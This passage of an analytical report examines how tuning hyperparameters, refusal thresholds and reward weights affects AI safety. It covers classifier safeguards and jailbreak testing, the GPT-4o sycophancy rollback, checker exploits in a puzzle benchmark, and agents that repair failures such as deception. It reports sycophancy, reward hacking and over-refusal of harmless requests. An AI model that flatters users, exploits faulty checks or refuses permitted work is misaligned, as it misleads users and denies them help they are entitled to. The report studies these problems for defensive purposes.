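On Walker2D, PBT led random search after 50 million steps and then barely improved, while random search more than doubled its score. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of collapse. In one, the settings shrink too early because exploring less improves results immediately. In the other, repeated copying makes the agents too similar, which can happen even when all the settings are fixed. On Humanoid, an agent can get stuck running on one leg because any attempt to change its gait makes it fall.

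*Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Cheng, 2024) describes another method meant to protect slow starters. It compares agents in random pairs instead of always copying from the leaders. The weaker agent in each pair takes the stronger one's weights and moves its own settings in a direction based on the difference between them.

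These methods make better long-term choices but still use the same score. They would help with a safety problem that lowered the reward late in training, but not with one that the reward didn't measure.

### Settings that work only for the seeds used

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the initial weights and the agent's random actions. Results in reinforcement learning can vary greatly between seeds, so a search may find settings that happen to suit the seeds it used.

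*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tested this by tuning on some seeds and scoring the chosen settings on others. The table shows average results on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, where lower numbers are better. DEHB is an evolutionary tuner that tries many configurations on short runs and continues the best ones.

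| Seeds used for tuning | Random search: tuning seeds | Random search: new seeds | DEHB: tuning seeds | DEHB: new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

With one, three or five tuning seeds, DEHB looked better than random search but did much worse on new seeds every time. More tuning seeds helped random search up to a point but did not help DEHB on this task. Averaging over ten seeds also made the search harder, as the worse scores on the tuning seeds show.

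The tuners ranked differently on larger tasks, where DEHB was the most consistent. PB2, a variant of PBT that chooses new settings by Bayesian optimisation, did about five times worse on new seeds in the video game Bigfish. Eimer and colleagues still recommend automated tuning because it could match or beat hand-tuned settings with less than a twelfth of the computation. They advise researchers to keep tuning seeds and test seeds separate and to report both.

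Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, found that running each configuration several times did not help a search find settings that performed better across seeds. They recommend Bayesian optimisation with a selection rule designed for noisy scores. Using too few seeds can also distort comparisons between algorithms. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned settings on two of six environments, and the conclusions varied more with three tuning seeds than with 100.

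If a team deploys the model that PBT trained, it can test that model directly, and it doesn't matter whether the schedule would work again. If it reuses the settings to train another model, an earlier safety result may not carry over. In the UK AISI experiments on cheating, for example, changing only the seed greatly altered how often a model framed a colleague. A team should therefore repeat its safety tests after every retraining, even with identical settings.

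### Exploration that a final test can't see

A high exploration rate can cause harm during training that is not visible in the finished agent. Cliff walking, a standard textbook task, is an example. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between the corners are a cliff, and the shortest safe path runs along its edge.

Suppose the agent has learned this path but still acts at random 10% of the time, choosing among four directions. It then has a 2.5% chance of moving in any particular wrong direction at each step. Eleven steps are dangerous: the first, where moving right leads over the cliff, and the ten directly above the cliff. Ignoring detours, the chance of falling in an episode is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. If the agent acts at random 1% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9975¹¹, or about 3%.

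| Exploration rate | Expected falls in 1,000 training episodes | Falls in a final test without exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 | 0 |
| 1% | 27 | 0 |
| Falls steadily from 10% to 0 | 127 | 0 |

A search that scores only the final test can't distinguish these three. It would choose whichever rate found the path soonest, which could easily be 10%. If the search instead scored the training episodes and deducted 100 points for a fall, the higher rate would lose about 24 points per episode and the lower rate about 3. Jaderberg and colleagues scored their agents on recent training episodes, so harm from exploration could affect the ranking if the reward included a penalty for it. Doulazmi and colleagues used separate evaluation episodes.

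The trials in a search can also cause harm. Forty configurations that each explored at 10% for 1,000 episodes would produce nearly 10,000 falls before the team had a finished agent. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but failures on that scale rule out this kind of search on a physical robot or with real patients.

Several recent studies measure safety during training. They compare training algorithms rather than hyperparameter searches, but a search could use the same measures. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, measures safety in simulated tasks by tracking when an agent touches or moves hazards, leaves a safe region or exceeds a speed limit.

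*CRAX* (2026) reports how far an agent exceeded its cost budget, averaged over all of training, as a fraction of that budget. The P3O algorithm had the highest average learning efficiency and learned faster than both Lagrange-multiplier methods on five of eight tasks, but it also had the worst violations on seven of the eight. On one task, its average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. A search that rewarded only fast learning would tend to pick P3O.

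*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the share of policies during training that satisfied the safety constraint. A standard method that adjusts the penalty for violations as it learns violated the constraint significantly, while the proposed method stayed safe during training and recovered quickly from an unsafe start. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts individual violations and records the point by which 90% of them had occurred. Violations became much rarer late in training, so measuring only the last few episodes would miss most of them.

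*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "safe during training" as keeping the expected cost of every policy the agent uses below a limit, so a single episode can still go badly wrong. If a fall has a cost of 100 and the limit is 3, an agent that falls in 2.7% of its episodes counts as safe, while one that falls in 24% does not.

### Tuning language models during training

In language-model training, exploration comes from the randomness of the sampled answers. Researchers often measure it by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when probability is spread over more candidates. For three candidate tokens, probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give an entropy of 0.83, while 87%, 12% and 2% give 0.44.

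Finding a good value by trial and error takes a lot of compute. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests six entropy coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5, and the whole study required more than 40 full training runs. PBT is attractive here because it can adjust a setting within a single round of parallel training.

The bias of population-based training (PBT) towards quick gains could be a serious problem when it tunes the KL coefficient β. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a grid search over batch size, sampling temperature and β. As in other sweeps, a very large β prevented the model from learning much. Removing the KL penalty sometimes brought rapid early improvement, often followed by a large drop in accuracy. If PBT ranked the models during the early improvement, it would copy those without a penalty, and it might have discarded the models with one by the time accuracy fell.

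PBT usually changes a setting by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, which makes this worse. Neither factor can raise a β of zero, so a group whose members had all reached zero could recover only if the program sometimes drew new values from the original range. The factors also don't cancel out, since one increase and one decrease together multiply a setting by 0.96. After 50 increases and 50 decreases, β would be at 13% of its original value even if it had no effect on the score. Doulazmi and colleagues used 0.8 and 1.25, which do cancel out. A team that lets PBT tune β should do the same and set a lower limit above zero.

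No published study appears to have used PBT to tune a language model's settings against a measure of safety. In the closest study, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) note that PBT has seen little use in language-model post-training. They trained groups of eight Qwen3.5 models on puzzles, on a mixture of mathematics, coding and other tasks, and on two tests of software tool use, and they selected models by accuracy or the share of tasks completed.

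Population-based training (PBT) did better than eight independent runs on all four benchmarks. With well-tuned starting settings, PBT raised average accuracy on the puzzles only from 75.4% to 77.6%. With poor starting settings, the independent runs fell to 40.9%, while PBT reached 76.4%. Copying models without changing any settings reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement came from replacing failed models with successful ones.

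Xu and colleagues also combined the final settings from one group into a single fixed configuration and trained new models with it. As with HalfCheetah, the new models did better than models with the original settings but not as well as the PBT group.

The searches included settings that can affect safety. They could turn an entropy-control method on or off, change its strength, and set the evaluation temperature anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75, though every model trained at a temperature of 1. Training used no KL penalty. Changing the evaluation temperature can raise a model's selection score without improving its weights, and the score didn't include refusals. Task scores usually vary little over this range, so if a team deployed a model at the temperature PBT chose, the effect of that temperature on refusals would be largely due to chance.

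The puzzle benchmark also shows how an exploit could have spread. Before the main experiments, Xu and colleagues found that about half the boards in a sliding-tile puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the points by always answering "no solution". In a number game, the checker accepted operations that the rules forbade. They corrected both faults. Without the corrections, the same checker would have supplied the training reward, selection score and test result, so all eight models could have learned to exploit the faults while test accuracy rose.

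## Deployed systems: refusal thresholds and reward weights

A company that runs an AI service has to set refusal thresholds and reward weights without knowing which of its users' requests are harmful. A refusal threshold is the classifier risk score above which the system blocks a request. The best threshold depends on how rare harmful requests are.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The average risk score is 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

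| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22,748 | 22,750 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,350 | 1,366 |
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a threshold of 3, the filter stops 84% of the harmful requests and blocks only 0.14% of the harmless ones. But harmless requests are so much more common that they make up about 94% of the blocked requests. A search that counted every error equally would remove the filter rather than use either threshold, because letting through all 100 harmful requests in a million still gives an accuracy of 99.99%.

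Even if the search could pick any threshold, the filter would still block almost nothing. A harmful request is exp(4s − 8) times as likely as a harmless one to have a score of s. Suppose there are N harmless requests for each harmful one, and a miss counts as much as w false blocks. Blocking is worthwhile when w · exp(4s − 8) exceeds N, so the best threshold is 2 + log(N/w)/4. With N = 9,999 and w = 1, this is about 4.3. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 47 and miss 62 of the 100 harmful ones.

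Giving misses more weight lowers the best threshold, to 3.2 at w = 100 and 2.6 at w = 1,000. Someone has to choose w. Moving the threshold from 3 to 2 stops about 14 more harmful requests and blocks about 21,400 more harmless ones, which is nearly 1,600 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. That trade may be good for requests about biological weapons and terrible for requests about mild insults.

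Misses are also hard to measure because harmful requests are so rare. A random sample of 5,000 requests from this service would contain half a harmful request on average, so it would give a decent estimate of false blocks but almost no information about misses. Developers therefore tend to measure false blocks on ordinary traffic and misses on a collection of prompts designed to get past the safeguards.

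### Searching for thresholds under a cap

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give an unusually clear account of a threshold search. Their system at Anthropic used one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. They swept over combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that stopped the most attacks without exceeding three limits on false refusals:

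- 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded system on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- 5% on single-message WildChat conversations
- 5 percentage points above the unguarded system on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal

This search did not favour thresholds that block nothing, because it compared rates on separate datasets instead of adding up errors in real traffic. But stopping more attacks always favours lower thresholds, so the search would lower them until false refusals were as close to the cap as possible. The people who set the caps therefore largely determined the thresholds, just as whoever sets the lower limit on β determines the result of a search on proxy reward. Methods that certify a threshold can guarantee that it meets such a cap, but someone still has to choose the cap.

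The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. The guarded system blocked 95% of attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The researchers describe these attacks as held out from training, not from the threshold sweep, so the 95% figure may be slightly optimistic, though there was little room to overfit two thresholds to thousands of attacks. False refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers covered.

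An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reduced the 44% figure to 0.38% partly by describing permitted content in more detail, expanding the training data and narrowing the scope to chemical weapons. When they applied the new method to the prototype's broader subject matter, the refusal rate was about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. A better classifier can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed attacks, which moving a threshold can't do. However, the attacks in this comparison came from people who had targeted the prototype, so the newer system may have had an easier test.

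Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set thresholds for the first two so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and calibrated the third's main classifier the same way. They counted a serious vulnerability when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
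|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an accurate one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers contrast the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the improvement appears much smaller in their table, where their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The gain in protection is also uncertain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions, the payments to testers and the underlying models also changed between rounds. The results are good evidence that a system can combine strong protection with few refusals, but weak evidence for the exact ranking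 of the systems.

The production version has two thresholds, and false alarms have very different consequences at each. The first applies to a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, and only about one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a block. A false alarm at the first threshold leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal, so a team can set it low.

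The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In the experiments that led to this design, Cunningham and colleagues chose such weights by minimising the number of successful attacks in the test set. This probably did little harm, because equal weights worked almost as well and testers later tried new attacks on the finished system.

OpenAI set its threshold by a different rule in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks that content for dangerous assistance. OpenAI chose a threshold for the fast classifier that would catch at least 95% of biology content. In testing, the classifier caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of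 the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI said it had prioritized catching dangerous content and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

For every 100 dangerous examples in the difficult set, the reasoning model missed about 16 and flagged about 46 harmless ones. Neither figure is an estimate for live traffic. In the million-request example, the filter with a threshold of 3 also caught 84% of harmful requests, but only 6% of the requests it blocked were harmful.

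Refusal thresholds can differ between users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained so that OpenAI can make its refusals stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. The formula for the best threshold supports this. If a miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, the best threshold is 3.2 when one request in 10,000 is harmful, but 2.0 in a group where one in 100 is. The system card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra did better than its predecessors on both. Plotting both is more useful than reporting either rate alone, because a model can easily improve one at the expense of the other.

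### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made false alarms less harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (the use of a model's answers to train a competitor). For a harmless user, a fallback is usually better than a refusal, which justifies a stricter filter. In the earlier example, making a false alarm one-fifth as harmful lowers the best threshold by 0.4. This works only if the weaker model can't give much dangerous help.

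Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company sets its classifiers to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Despite this margin, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after their report, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so it considered the bypass minor, but it still trained a stricter classifier before the model returned on 1 July.

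Two more Anthropic announcements describe later changes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) covers an August update, and *Made with Fable 5.1* covers the next version of the model. The table compares the reported effects on harmless and harmful requests.

| Change | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Fallbacks of all kinds in under 5% of sessions | No compliance with single-message cyberattack requests in one outside test |
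| New cybersecurity classifier, July | More false alarms in routine coding, no figure given | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| New biology rules and retrained classifier, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" triggers, no figure given |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | No critical-severity bypass found, no miss rate given |

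No row gives both error rates for the same change. The August announcement gives a precise figure for fallbacks but none for misses, so a reader can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much, if any, from letting more harmful requests through. Another explanation for the 60% reduction in Fable 5.1 is that Anthropic began to allow the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that the old rules had correctly blocked became permissible. A search that minimised interventions could achieve the same reduction by loosening the rules until the filter rarely triggered.

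The launch figure of 5% is also hard to compare with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of 50-request sessions would include at least one.

An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In a small test reported on the website seconds0, the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was too small to show whether the safeguards really block basic biology more often than virology, but it shows that a low average can coexist with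 near-total refusal in one subject. A search that capped only the average could therefore produce a filter that was useless to biologists.

Typed test questions may understate the problem. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. For some requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5 without telling users, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so a company that used complaints to tune a hidden filter would miss them.

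Outside measurements can supply some of the missing figures. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested many models on the same dangerous biology queries and found refusal rates from under 10% to almost 100%. Fallbacks complicate measurements of usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference in pass rates doesn't cleanly measure how much a fallback reduces performance.

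Company reports are valuable because they cover real users and real consequences, including the withdrawal of a major product, but they are much weaker as evidence about tuning. The August update changed the rules and the training data together, and Anthropic published no comparison that separated their effects. None of the four Fable announcements gives a threshold or explains how the company chose it. Some of this secrecy is justified. OpenAI, for example, withholds details that could help attackers. But companies also choose which successes to publish, and customers notice a drop in false alarms much more readily than a change in misses.

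### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reward weights can cause similar trouble before a model reaches any filter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings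 in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 15% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.65. Now suppose the team adds another signal, also weighted at 15%, that gives the two answers the same scores as approval does. The primary signal's share falls to 70%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, although the honest answer would have stayed ahead if the team had added only one of the two signals.

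OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. A search that tuned one weight at a time could also miss sycophancy that results from the combination. A search over combinations could catch it, but only if its score measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had research projects on problems related to sycophancy, but its launch process did not test the combined model for it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in live comparisons seemed to like it. The live comparisons relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so they were unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. In hands-on tests, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its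 tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' unease and completed the rollout on 25 April. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account describes an automated search over reward weights or explains how OpenAI chose the weights. The case is therefore evidence about the score used to select a version rather than about automating the selection. A search that ranked the two versions by user approval would presumably also have chosen the update, and it could not have included the testers' doubts unless someone had turned them into a score.

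The cause is also less certain than retellings often suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs signal. User memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and revise its training techniques and system prompts to discourage sycophancy. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them is testers' impressions and the live comparisons look good.

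The new tests would also give an automated search a better target than approval. Researchers have since assigned AI agents the task of reducing sycophancy in small models.

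## AI agents that tune safety training

A classical tuner such as Bayesian optimisation can change only the settings on its list, and it receives only a score from each trial. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and read their output, can also write new training data, edit the training code or switch to a different method. It can read the logs to find out why a trial failed. If it can also see how the evaluation works, it has many more ways to raise the score without improving the model.

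Agents are not especially good at choosing hyperparameter values. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 24 hours each to tune the training of a small language model, and ran every search with three seeds. The score measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. The default settings scored about 0.991.

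| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Qwen3.5 27B | 14 listed settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 listed settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5 27B | The training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | The training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a Bayesian method | 14 listed settings | 0.9768 |
| Classical tuner combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 listed settings | 0.9739 |

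The Qwen agent barely improved on the defaults and did worse than random search when it could change only the listed settings. Editing the code let the Claude agent match TPE. In the best method, a classical tuner ran the search and the language model made a suggestion on 30% of trials. None of these scores measured safety, and newer models may do better.

### An agent that repairs one failure at a time

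*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that starts from one example of a safety failure and fine-tunes the model to remove that failure.

1. The agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of query trigger the failure. For each one it generates 20 harmful queries and 20 similar but harmless ones.
2. It divides the hypotheses into training, validation and test data. The test hypotheses differ markedly from the training ones.
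3. It picks the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter (a small set of added weights that training adjusts), the share of ordinary training examples and the weight of each hypothesis.
4. It fine-tunes the model, reads the results of this and all earlier runs, and picks new values. The experiments allowed 30 rounds.

The agent had to get the failure rate on harmful queries below 5% and lose no more than 1% on tests of general ability. Within those limits, it tried to minimise overly defensive answers to harmless queries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers.

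One repair lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate on a public sycophancy test from 68.0% to 42.0%. A separate repair raised its political neutrality score from 45.7% to 70.4%. After both repairs, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, was 52.4%, compared with 52.9% before. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was 31.5% before the repairs, 33.5% after the sycophancy repair, and 31.2% after the neutrality repair. These figures show no clear loss of ability, but their margins of error, about 2.5 points, are too wide to confirm that the agent stayed within its 1% limit.

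On A3's own test data, the repaired model was sycophantic only 5.3% of the time. The public test measures sycophancy differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a team that saw only A3's test would think it had almost eliminated sycophancy, which remained common on the public test.

The agent had less success with Llama 3.1 8B, which lost general abilities much more easily. To prevent this, the agent made 85% of the training data ordinary examples, and the sycophancy rate fell by only a little over 2%. When the researchers instead reused the settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy dropped from 46% to 12%, close to guessing. Copying the numerical settings of a safety repair from one model to another can therefore be dangerous.

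### Ten failures and several benchmarks

The strongest evidence for automated search on safety scores comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

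In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a description of its next method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model. The rules banned benchmark data and training examples written by a stronger model, and an AI monitor checked the code before each run.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap that training closed:

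closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If a method fails to improve the result on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

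| Failure | Safety gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Deception | 82% | A different deception dataset |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks that use software tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about people in new occupations |
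| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the search |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations built on false premises |

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The lead was smaller on deception, where Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

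The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people received no scores and could not revise their ideas. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 is also likely to overstate how well that attempt works. A fairer conclusion is that automated trial and error beat expert proposals made without feedback. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. Thirty such runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

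The agents' methods did not fully preserve the models' general ability. The check rejected a method only if a model's 95% confidence interval on any of three tests lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten would be drops about once in a thousand times.

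### What the held-out checks establish

For every failure, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on held-out data the agents had never seen, so the gains probably didn't come only from quirks of the benchmarks used in the search. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out data that tested the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. A method that reduces lying under pressure, for example, may not reduce lying on instruction, which is a different mechanism. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out data came from another part of a benchmark used in the search.

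The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods. They applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test for several turns. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

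The audits are the better test, because nobody used their results to select these methods. For two failures, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods.

| Method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

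On prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the benchmark gap and moved the audit score 86% of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, it closed 82% of the benchmark gap but moved the audit score only 28% of the way. Moving up to the middle of the ranking produced nearly all the audit gains. Too few methods were audited to tell whether further search had stopped helping or was helping slowly. The worst deception method scored worse on the audit than no training at all, despite a positive benchmark score.

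Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model less safe. Similarly, three larger runs on jailbreaks each improved the benchmark they optimised, but the average change on the other three tests was within 0.03 of zero.

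A varied set of benchmarks doesn't guarantee transfer either. In one extra sycophancy run, the agents could train only with methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winner scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary run's winner but did worse in the audits, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

### Refusing more to look safer

The jailbreak runs also limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that broke this limit closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for those that kept to it. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%. A search that optimised for either benchmark alone would have favoured models that refused too many harmless requests.

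The same thing happened when 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri audits as the selection score. The best permitted model scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too often. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 exceeded the over-refusal limit.

In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winning configuration met the limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, a margin well within measurement error. The search went right up to the limit, as with the classifier thresholds at Anthropic.

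### Gains from numbers, data and methods

A3 tuned numerical settings and data weights together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Two side comparisons suggest that both mattered. Training on an older sycophancy dataset with A3's best settings gave a higher failure rate than training on A3's data. When the researchers trained Llama on A3's data with Qwen's settings, Llama's general ability collapsed.

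The August study separates the contributions better, though only for sycophancy in one 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change.

| What the agents could use | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term in the training objective | 18.7% |
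| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

The restrictions covered only the data and the objective, so agents could adjust hyperparameters such as the learning rate in every run. In the most restricted run, tuning these and choosing public data closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Letting agents create data brought no measurable further improvement. Most of the improvement came from the KL term, which trains the model to match the output of a less sycophantic version of itself. RLHF instead uses KL divergence to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. The final gain came mainly from adjusting the model's internal activity to create a better version for it to imitate.

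Each row describes a single run, and the researchers did not check these methods on held-out tests. No run kept the data and method fixed and varied only the numerical settings. Many of the agents' methods included a familiar safety-relevant setting, with 63% either penalising KL divergence from the original model or mixing in ordinary training data to preserve general ability. The study doesn't report the effect of changing only the strength of the KL penalty.

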